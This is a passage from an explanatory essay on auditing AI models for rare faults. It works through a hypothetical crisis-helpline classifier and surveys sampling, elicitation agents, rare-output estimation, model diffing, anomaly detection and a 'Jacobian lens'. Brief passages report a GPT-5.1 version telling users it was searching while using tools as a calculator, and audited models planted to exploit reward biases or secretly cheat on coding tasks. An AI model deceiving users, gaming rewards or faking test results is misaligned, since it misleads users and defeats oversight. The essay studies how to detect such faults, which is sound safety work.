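of the outcome's variance. As with average attributions, the regional phrase loses to weaker but more common features. It contributes about 0.000081 to the variance of the helpline model's score, less than the 0.000099 from a feature that is present in 1 message in 100 and shifts the score by only 0.1.

A different outcome can reverse this. Suppose the helpline collects 1,000 urgent messages that the model missed and 1,000 that it handled correctly. If 1 in 20 of the missed messages contains the phrase, it appears in about 50 of them and almost none of the others. For an irrelevant feature present in 50 messages, the chance that all 50 would be in the same group is less than one in 100 trillion, so the phrase would stand out even in a dictionary with a million features. This works only if the dictionary has a feature for the phrase, or a combination of features that amounts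 to one.

This difference may explain why sparse autoencoders helped so little in the audits. Movva and colleagues had an outcome for every text, which the program used to select features. The auditing agent had features from 50 general questions and no record of which answers were bad. The helpline can create such a record only if someone reads messages that the model marked as not urgent, or if enough people complain that the model missed their urgent messages.

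## Methods that look for rare patterns directly

Without complaints or a record of missed messages to work from, an investigator can still do better than reading random texts. The investigator can sample some groups of texts more heavily than others. Programs can also search for inputs that trigger a given behaviour, estimate the probability of an event nobody has observed, or look for unusual activity inside the model. Each method relies on an assumption about the pattern in place of an example of it.

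### Sampling small groups more heavily

Suppose everyone who uses the regional phrase lives in one region, which sends 500 of the helpline's 50,000 daily messages. The phrase then occurs in five of those 500, or 1 in 100. If the investigator draws 1,000 messages from that region, the chance of missing the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, compared with 90.5% for 1,000 messages from the whole country. The investigator can still calculate the phrase's national rate by multiplying its rate in the region by the region's share of messages, which gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

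This assumes that the investigator knows which group to sample. Someone who doesn't could divide the sample equally among all the regions. If there are 20, each contributes 50 of the 1,000 messages, and the chance of missing the phrase is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. This is an improvement because the region supplies 5% of the sample instead of 1%. With 100 regions of equal size, an equal division wouldn't help, because the region would still supply 1%. The investigator also has to think of dividing messages by region, because dividing them by length or time of day would help only if the phrase were concentrated in one of those groups.

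OpenAI similarly distinguishes between targeted evaluations and deployment simulation when testing a new model. Targeted evaluations use prompts about past or predicted risks, so they can cover behaviours that hardly ever occur in real use. Deployment simulation has the new model respond to past conversations and counts the bad answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested how well each method predicted the behaviour of GPT-5.4 after its release. Simulation estimated the rate of bad answers better than targeted evaluation with challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. When the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

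Simulation can also reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. AlgeriaTech News reports that simulation exposed a version of GPT-5.1 that used browser tools as a calculator while telling users it was searching. The same article gives the method's limit as about one case in 200,000 messages. At that frequency, an investigator needs about 600,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that auditors need both a large enough sample and a method sensitive enough to notice the misbehaviour. The regional phrase is common enough to appear in a simulation of that size, but the auditor would still have to recognize that "not urgent" was the wrong label.

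### Searching for inputs that produce a behaviour

A program can write a revealing text, so researchers don't have to wait for one to turn up. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write varied prompts that produce a target behaviour in another model. Their agents had a 100% success rate on part of a standard list of harmful behaviours and an 85% success rate at making the model state falsehoods.

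The main assumption is that someone can describe the behaviour. For the helpline, the description could be "a message from a person in danger that scores below 0.1". This description doesn't mention the phrase, so finding the phrase would be a real discovery. But the program also needs a way to recognize danger that doesn't depend on the helpline model. If it uses a second model trained on the same regional archive, both models may make the same mistake.

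The search also needs signs of progress. Suppose a program changes one word at a time and keeps the changes that lower the score. If each word of the regional phrase lowers the score slightly, the program can build the phrase step by step. If only the complete phrase has an effect, three correct words score the same as none. With a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens, there are about five quintillion four-token sequences, far too many to try at random. An agent that writes natural messages has a better chance, provided it can write in the region's dialect.

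Jones and colleagues point out that optimizing prompts may find triggers too rare to come up in practice, and may miss real ones by searching among the wrong kinds of input. A successful search also doesn't show how often the behaviour will occur, because the search is designed to move away from ordinary inputs.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a search that keeps track of probability. It starts with *N* random prompts and grades how severe each response is. It keeps a fixed share *p*₀ of the prompts, those with the most severe responses, and varies them slightly to make a new set of *N*, rejecting any variation that falls below the current level of severity. It repeats this until the severity reaches the level of interest. After *r* completed rounds, if *n* of the current *N* prompts reach that level, the estimate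 is

probability = *p*₀ʳ × (*n* / *N*)

For example, if the program keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds and then finds that 20 of 100 prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The program would have examined roughly 400 prompts. Random sampling would need 15,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that reaches the target.

Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours that waste computing power, overlong answers and repetitive ones. They produced severe cases in all ten open-weight models they tried, and overlong answers in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical procedure, not messages from users. The estimates varied substantially with the version of this procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in deployment.

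This method assumes that small changes to mild cases lead towards severe ones. That is reasonable for answer length, since a prompt that produces a long answer may need only a small change to produce a longer one. It would fail for a four-word phrase that has no effect until all four words are present.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Sometimes an investigator can name a problematic output but has never seen the model produce it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of estimating the probability of such an output.

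The first, importance sampling, draws texts from an altered distribution *q* in which the output is more common, then corrects for the alteration:

probability = (1/*n*) Σ [ *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ) ] × *e*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of text *x*ᵢ under the original distribution, and *e*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the text produces the output and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the helpline's investigator puts the regional phrase in half of 1,000 test messages. These messages are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each counts as 1/5,000 of a case. If the model misjudges all 500 of them and no others, the estimate is (500/5,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

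The investigator in this example already knows the phrase, but Wu and Hilton's programs search for a suitable *q* automatically. One uses gradients to find the tokens at each position that make the output more likely, and samples those tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, replacing one token at a time and spending more time on texts that make the output more likely.

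The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require any text that produces the output. It runs the model on *n* ordinary texts, splits each final activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives *n*² artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 texts. The method then calculates what share of them would produce the output. It assumes that the two parts vary independently.

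Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three small language models with eight kinds of random text, such as sequences of Spanish words or pieces of computer code. For each kind, they chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and gave each method a budget of roughly 65,536. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the loss is

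*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table shows the average losses.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every output | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling with gradients | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
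| Importance sampling with a random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best in all three models, but even its lowest average loss is about what you would get by overestimating every probability tenfold. In the largest model, the random walk did better than the gradient method, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the gradient method ignoring interactions between tokens.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because search can't always succeed. Suppose a model applies a cryptographic hash, a function that turns each text into a seemingly random code. Finding a text that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability can be estimated by treating the outputs as random. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. They concluded that the method's independence assumption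 limited its accuracy.

These losses also make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which an investigator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no text that produced the output and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

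Parulekar and Liu's own method narrows in on the rare output in stages, as Eshra and colleagues' does, but it varies the activations instead of the prompts. It was less biased than recombination, although its errors varied more between outputs. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, it had the lowest loss in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer recombination, since an estimate of zero could lead them to stop investigating too early. The new method assumes that a distribution fitted to ordinary activations also describes the extreme ones.

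Wu and Hilton's test used random strings of tokens and single-token outputs, conditions far from those of a chatbot in use. At the helpline, "not urgent" is a common output, so the investigator would have to define the event as an urgent message that receives that label. Extrapolation would then estimate the event's probability without identifying the phrase that causes it.

### Rare answers to the same question

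An output can also be rare by chance, when a model answers the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took each model's most likely answer, choosing the highest-scoring token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

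| Model | Most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

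Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling here too. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered version, and corrected for the difference. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and gave matching estimates. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works well only if the altered version gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original.

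This more efficient method let Angell and colleagues test how much wording matters. They had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 0.19. A test that uses a single wording of each request can therefore miss a serious weakness, just as a helpline test written in standard speech would miss the regional phrase.

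### Forecasting from a small test

A developer also needs to know what will happen with requests that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts start from each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that it produces the behaviour. They convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a simple trend. If it holds here, the score of the riskiest of *n* queries rises linearly with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger *n*.

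Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, that figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

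For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling whole answers. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from their own estimates, which count any harmful answer. They divided their 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to forecast the highest probability among the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. But with 25 versions of each request, nearly every request must have had versions in both parts, so this was an easier test than forecasting for new requests.

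Forecasting assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contained, and that unseen cases continue the trend of the seen ones. The regional phrase could break the second assumption. Suppose that, in messages without the phrase, the helpline model underestimates urgency by at most 0.2 in a sample of 100 and 0.25 in a sample of 1,000. A forecaster might expect a maximum of about 0.3 in a sample of 10,000. But a sample of that size will contain the phrase once on average, and the model will underestimate the urgency of any message containing it by 0.9.

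### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often update a model by training it further, and an investigator can then compare the new version with the earlier one. Suppose the helpline's developers added the regional archive in the latest round of training and kept the previous model. An investigator can run both models on a month of messages, about 1.5 million, and sort the messages by how much their scores changed. About 150 contain the phrase, and each one's score fell by 0.9. If no other score changed by more than 0.3, those 150 messages will be at the top of the list.

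This avoids the problem with averages because the program ranks individual messages by the size of the change. No one has to read 1.5 million messages or know which ones were urgent. The method assumes that the earlier version lacks the fault. If both versions learned from the archive, their scores will agree and comparing them won't help find the fault.

Researchers can compare the insides of two models too. *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), lists comparison before and after further training among the ways to study how safety behaviour, such as refusing toxic requests, develops. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for two models, A and B. Leaving out constant terms, it rebuilds their activations as

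*x̂*ᴬ = Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴬ and *x̂*ᴮ = Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᴮ

Each feature has one activity *f*ᵢ but a separate direction *d*ᵢ in each model. If its direction is close to zero in model A but not in model B, the feature may represent something that only B has learned. An investigator can then read the texts that activate the feature.

Like other sparse autoencoders, a crosscoder learns common features more readily than rare ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a 2026 paper that compares models of different designs, trained its crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chatbot conversations. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens of such text has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that sample.

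According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), small changes are also hard to find because further training mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already has, and existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow training causes. The paper proposes a version designed for those changes. Minder and colleagues' auditing agent used a similar comparison to identify how a model had been trained, but a fault learned from a few examples would probably leave fainter traces than that training did.

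### Flagging unusual activity inside the model

When there is no earlier version, an investigator can compare new inputs with ordinary ones. A program records the model's activations on a reference set of texts that the investigator trusts, then flags any new text whose activations are very different. One simple measure of the difference is

distance² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is the new activation, *μ* is the average activation on the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the reference activations vary in each direction. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives extra weight to directions in which they hardly vary. If the standard deviation in one direction is 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the total. If the standard deviation is 2, the same deviation adds only 0.25. A seldom-used direction can therefore raise the distance sharply, whereas in an average it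 would barely count.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such measures on models with known quirks. Their detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They think the approach may be useful when little is at stake, but probably needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it for serious risks.

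An imperfect detector could still greatly reduce the number of messages an investigator has to read. Suppose one flags 99% of the helpline messages that contain the regional phrase and 1% of all the others. On an average day, it flags about 505 messages, and about five of them contain the phrase. That is roughly 1 in 100, the same rate as in the region where callers use the phrase, but the investigator doesn't need to know which region that is. Reading 300 flagged messages would give about a 95% chance of seeing the phrase. Many of the other flagged messages will be harmless oddities, so the investigator would have to check each one to see whether the model misjudged it.

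The detector assumes that the fault produces unusual activations and that the reference set contains no examples of it. If the model handles the phrase by combining common features in an ordinary way, the distance may be small. The phrase will also look normal if the reference set includes the regional archive. Removing the archive would solve that problem, but an investigator who trusts the training data has no obvious reason to remove it.

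## Whether a broad understanding of a model can include its rare patterns

An anomaly detector might lead an investigator to the regional phrase, but the person deciding whether the helpline should keep using the model wants to know how the model behaves, and why, across all the messages it may receive. Knowing this would be a broad understanding of the model. The term can refer to at least four kinds of knowledge, and rare patterns can be missing from any of them.

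### Four kinds of broad understanding

One kind of broad understanding is the ability to predict what a model will do with new inputs. An investigator can test this by guessing the model's output for random messages and counting the correct guesses. Someone who knew everything about the helpline model except the regional phrase would be wrong about 1 message in 10,000, so they would get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 guesses about nine times out of ten.

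Broad understanding can also consist of general rules, such as "words that express distress raise the urgency score". Such rules are useful because they apply to messages nobody has examined, but this also makes them risky when the model has exceptions. A rule that informal expressions have little effect might hold for thousands of expressions but fail for the regional phrase.

Some researchers hope to list every feature that a model represents, including the rare ones, but nobody has a complete list for a large model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. His 30 million seems to include every entry in the largest dictionary, of which only about 12 million were live. A complete list would also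 be too long for anyone to read. At ten seconds per label, one person working full-time would need about 42 years to read 30 million labels and about 1,400 years to read a billion.

A list of features doesn't explain how they work together. In Anthropic's research notes of July 2024, Chris Olah asked how researchers who had split a large model into understandable pieces could then understand the whole model. He expected them to face this challenge after they had overcome the technical hurdles.

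Another kind of broad understanding is knowing a model's main mechanisms. An investigator could know that the helpline model adds up the effects of the words in a message without knowing that one phrase has an effect of −0.9.

Something similar happens with very small language models. If a model has a single attention layer and nothing else, researchers can calculate from its weights how each token affects its predictions in combination with each other token, apart from the influence of position. The results fill two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which is far too much to read. In the same notes, Nicholas Turner and colleagues explain how they choose which tokens to display. They score each token by

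(strongest attention it receives) × (strongest effect on the output) × (frequency in the training data)

The first factor also gives more weight to attention from common tokens. If one of two otherwise alike tokens is a thousand times rarer, its effects must be a thousand times as strong for it to rank equally. The researchers have access to nearly the whole mechanism, but the version people can read still favours frequent tokens.

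### Measuring how well rules describe a model

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, tried to measure how well someone understands a model through general rules about it. They were concerned that people generalise informally from a few heatmaps. In one film review, for example, "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48, the highest in the sentence. A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to very positive words.

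An ExSum rule makes such a conclusion precise enough to test. One part of the rule specifies which words it applies to, and the other gives a range for their attributions. In this case, the rule is that words more positive than "memorable", according to people's ratings, have attributions between 0.48 and 1. Three measures describe its quality:

coverage = share of all words to which the rule applies

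validity = share of those words whose attribution is in the predicted range

sharpness = 1 − (share of all attributions that would fall in that range)

Sharpness is necessary because a rule that allowed every possible value would always be valid. The "memorable" rule had a sharpness of 99.8%, but it covered only 1.6% of words and held for 3.1% of those. To make it hold 90% of the time, the researchers had to lower the bottom of the range from 0.48 to −0.01. Sharpness then fell to 28.6%, and the rule predicted little more than that very positive words seldom count against a positive review.

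Zhou and colleagues then wrote a set of nine rules for the same model, using 300 sentences to adjust each rule to a validity of about 90%. They tested the set on 1,910 other sentences.

| Words the rule applies to | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words, such as "the" and "of" | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
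| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Names of people | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Negation words | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| All nine rules, on new sentences | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

Attributions fell within the predicted ranges 89.4% of the time (the validity), but random attributions would do so about 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call the result a crude understanding that misses many subtleties. It still corrected some expectations, such as the assumption that stop words hardly affect the sentiment of a review. Over a third of them had attributions outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05.

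All three measures are averages over words, so they weight each kind of word by its frequency. If the rule for negation words always failed, the validity of the whole set would fall by only about one percentage point. Stop words affect the total roughly 40 times as much.

The effect is stronger in their second experiment, where a model judged whether two questions have the same meaning. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a question, but negation words made up only 0.4% of all words. Zhou and colleagues wrote one rule for negation words in pairs that the model judged different (0.3%) and another for those in pairs that it judged the same (0.1%). The second rule had a sharpness of 7.2%, so almost any attribution would have satisfied it. Overlooking a "not" could make the model's answer wrong in the pairs it judged the same, yet the full set of eleven rules still had a validity of 90%.

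If messages average 40 words and the regional phrase has four, the phrase accounts for 1 word in 100,000. The nine film-review rules were wrong about 10.6% of words, a share more than 10,000 times as large. As with fidelity, a set of helpline rules could have nearly perfect validity and still be wrong about the phrase every time.

This is a limit of the overall score. An investigator who knows about the phrase can write a rule for it, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a useful rule may have low coverage. Their software also lets users list the words whose attributions fall outside the predicted range. In 20,000 helpline messages, a validity of 90% would put about 80,000 words on that list, typically including eight from the phrase. Sorting the list by distance from the predicted range could bring those eight near the top.

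### The argument against relying on a broad picture

The case for doubting that a broad understanding covers rare patterns has four premises:

1. People can take in only a few items about a model.
2. The methods that choose these items favour frequent patterns.
3. Some patterns with grave consequences are rare.
4. Readers believe that an account of a model is more complete than it is.

If the first three premises are true, a broad picture of a model gives little assurance that it has no rare but serious faults. The fourth is that people will probably feel assured anyway, so someone who rejects it still has to answer the rest of the argument.

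The first premise is true of what people can keep in mind. Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours writing each set of rules, even with software designed for the purpose. They also tried making a separate rule for every word that appeared in 30 explanations, but this produced more than 500 rules, with very different ranges for similar words, and they considered them almost impossible to make sense of. The premise is weaker for an account that people can search, because they don't have to memorise it. A pharmacist, for example, doesn't know every drug interaction by heart but can look up a rare one in seconds.

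The second premise holds for averages and for scores such as fidelity and validity, but not for every method. A ranking by largest single effect, for example, puts the regional phrase above "alone". However, judging a selection by its average accuracy may discourage the less common choices. Zhou and colleagues compared rules based on texts chosen by SP-LIME with rules based on random texts. With ten texts and a separate rule for each word, SP-LIME's selection covered 49% of the words in new sentences, against 41% for the random texts. But across the different ways of writing rules, SP-LIME's selection generally had lower validity because it included too few common words.

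There is good evidence for the third premise as a general claim. OpenAI's estimates of how many messages show signs of a mental health emergency suggest that serious situations are a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic. The estimates don't show that any particular model handles those messages badly, so the premise gives an investigator a reason to look for rare faults without establishing that there are any.

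### How much a short account covers

A calculation shows how the first two premises work together. Suppose a model has a million patterns and their frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the *n*th most common occurs 1/*n* as often as the first. This is an assumption, because nobody has counted the patterns in a real model. The *k* most common patterns then account for this share of all occurrences:

share(*k*) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

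| Patterns in the account | Share of occurrences | Share of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 36% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 10% |

Each time the account becomes ten times longer, it covers only 16 percentage points more of what the model does. A person might learn 100 patterns but would have trouble learning 10,000, and even 10,000 would leave out about a third.

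Suppose 1,000 of the million patterns are grave, and that grave patterns are no more or less common than others. The top 100 patterns would have about a 10% chance of including at least one grave pattern. The top 10,000 would cover 68% of the model's behaviour but include only about ten grave patterns, or 1% of them.

The ten it includes would each operate more often than any of the 990, so a developer who wanted to reduce total harm could sensibly start with them. The account is much less useful to someone who needs to rule out grave faults. In real models, the remaining grave faults may be even rarer than in this example, because common faults produce more complaints and developers are more likely to have fixed them already.

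The percentages depend heavily on how quickly frequency declines. If the *n*th most common pattern occurs in proportion to 1/*n*^1.2 instead of 1/*n*, the top 100 account for 68% of occurrences. With 1/*n*^0.8, they account for only 11%. The top 100 are the same tiny fraction of the patterns in all three cases.

### Whether readers overestimate what they have learned

The fourth premise has the weakest support. Part of that support comes from a simulation in which Zhou and colleagues had a program generalise from a few explanations. The program recorded the attributions of one type of word and took the range containing the middle 90% of them. A reader who trusted this range would expect about 90% of new attributions to fall within it. The table shows the averages for randomly chosen texts.

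| Explanations read | Validity for strongly positive words | Validity for stop words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 73% |
| 10 | 75% | 84% |
| 30 | 82% | 86% |

These figures are all below 90%, and they are lowest when the reader has read the fewest explanations. We can't infer from them what real people would believe, since someone who had read only one explanation might well be cautious.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each, with colors indicating how much every word supposedly mattered to a model. The workers rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, and the colors already showed each word's importance, so nothing else should have affected the ratings. But people gave lower ratings to short words and higher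 ratings to words in short sentences. Strong positive or negative sentiment also raised the ratings. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length.

This shows that people misread even simple explanations, though it doesn't measure how complete they believe an explanation to be. Drawing on earlier research, Schuff and colleagues propose that people attribute human-like reasoning to a model and fill gaps in an explanation with whatever seems plausible to them, which could lead them to overestimate how complete the explanation is. Someone who learns that the helpline model responds to expressions of distress might assume that it treats regional speech as a sensible person would.

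Some evidence also counts against the premise. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, explanations made people who had received no warning slightly less confident in the faulty model, though not enough for them to reject it. The premise is plausible but has not been established for readers in general.

### Choosing patterns by harm

One reply to the argument is that an account doesn't have to select by frequency. It could rank patterns by how much damage they do:

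expected harm per day = (occurrences per day) × (chance of harm each time) × (severity)

In the helpline example, suppose "alone" wrongly moves someone ahead in the queue in a tenth of the 5,000 messages that contain it, and each case has a severity of 1. The word's expected harm is 500. Suppose also that a tenth of the five messages with the regional phrase come from people in danger, and the severity of missing one is 10,000. The phrase's expected harm is then 5,000, ten times that of "alone", even though the average attribution for "alone" was 333 times that for the phrase.

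The result depends on the severity someone chooses. If missing a person in danger counted for 500 instead of 10,000, the phrase would fall to 250 and rank below "alone". An organisation that wants to include every grave fault could rank only by severity, which is closer to the definition of importance used here.

Ranking by harm answers the second premise only for patterns that somebody has already found. It changes which candidates people report, but the regional phrase may never become a candidate. Harm can also guide the search. For example, if the helpline has a record of which people later needed an ambulance, it could explain more of their messages.

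### Accounts that people can search

A layered account could overcome the limits of a reader's memory. If the first page had 100 headings, each leading to a page with 100 more, and each of those led to 100 patterns, the account would hold a million patterns, and a reader could reach any of them in three choices. This works well for someone who already wonders how the model treats regional speech, but someone who doesn't has only the first page to go by, where a heading such as "informal language" gives little reason to look further.

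A language model could read all million entries instead and flag possible dangers. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless entry in 1,000, a person would have about 1,000 false alarms to examine, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. That is a reasonable amount of work for an important model, and the check would be as likely to catch a rare pattern as a common one.

The program would still depend on what the entries contain. If the phrase shares a feature with questions about opening hours and the label mentions only those questions, the program will miss the phrase. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits also often failed even when it had the right evidence. AI readers weaken the first premise considerably, but they can't make up for a list that is incomplete or badly labeled.

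### Rare behaviour from common parts

Each pattern has so far been treated as a separate fact to learn, but a model may produce rare behaviour by combining parts it uses all the time. Someone who understands the parts could then predict combinations they have never seen.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this. Researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. For each question, they made the same change inside the model, replacing its representation of France with that of China. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". The four questions used the same representation of the country, so an investigator wouldn't have to study each combination of country and question separately. If this held for 200 countries and 50 types of question, 250 parts would account for 10,000 combinations,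 including many that users rarely ask about.

The reply works less well for exceptions. Olah suggested in Anthropic's 2024 notes that models may have large numbers of "memorization features", each active extremely rarely. The helpline's regional phrase is such an exception, because the model learned its effect from one archive and no one could predict that effect from the other words.

Familiar features can also combine in unexpected ways. A thousand common features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Even if an investigator understands every feature alone, a few of these combinations might produce a harmful result that no single feature would produce. A commenter on an interpretability post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the same worry about combining many small mechanisms that each make sense.

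### What the global workspace covers

The France experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which may be the most ambitious recent attempt to describe how a language model reasons. Its central idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many other processes can use. The researchers looked for something with a similar role in Claude.

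Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change to an activation in one layer would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix *J* for each layer. For a new activation *h*, they calculate

token scores = *W* · norm(*J h*)

where norm adjusts the scale and *W* is the matrix that the model uses to convert final activations into token scores. The tokens with the highest scores are words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. For example, the lens shows "spider" while Claude works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word.

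The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens describes. About 25 of its word directions are active at a time, few enough for a person to read. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

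This is a broad understanding of the fourth kind, since it describes a main mechanism. It covers more than earlier methods in one respect, because the lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, however rare, whereas a sparse autoencoder may have no feature for a rare concept. But the lens can still miss what happens in rare contexts. A collection of 1,000 prompts will probably not include something that occurs in 1 prompt in 10,000, and any prompt that does include it counts for only a thousandth of the average.

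The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The helpline model's task is more like classifying sentiment than multi-step reasoning, so a model such as Claude might do it mostly outside the J-space. If so, the regional phrase could lower a message's score without any word in the lens's output revealing it.

An investigator could find the fault planted in one model with almost any prompt, but the fault planted in another only with prompts about code. The first model, from Anthropic's auditing game, had learned to exploit biases in its scoring. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens even when the user asked something unrelated, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The second had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its lens when it received ordinary coding requests, but not when the requests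 were about other subjects. A fault with a much narrower trigger might leave no sign outside the few messages that activate it.

The paper makes only limited claims about coverage. It recommends the lens as a low-compute way to flag transcripts for review, but it does not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. A harmful habit could become automatic and bypass the J-space, and a plan might involve a concept with no single-token name. The researchers also found lens readings they couldn't interpret.

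### How much assurance researchers expect

Researchers disagree about how much interpretability can achieve. Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models, a check with a high probability of finding many types of problem, including deception and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. One reason he gives is that organisations avoid using AI in some high-stakes settings because they can't set limits on its behaviour and even rare errors could do great harm. In 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that interpretability would very likely become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years.

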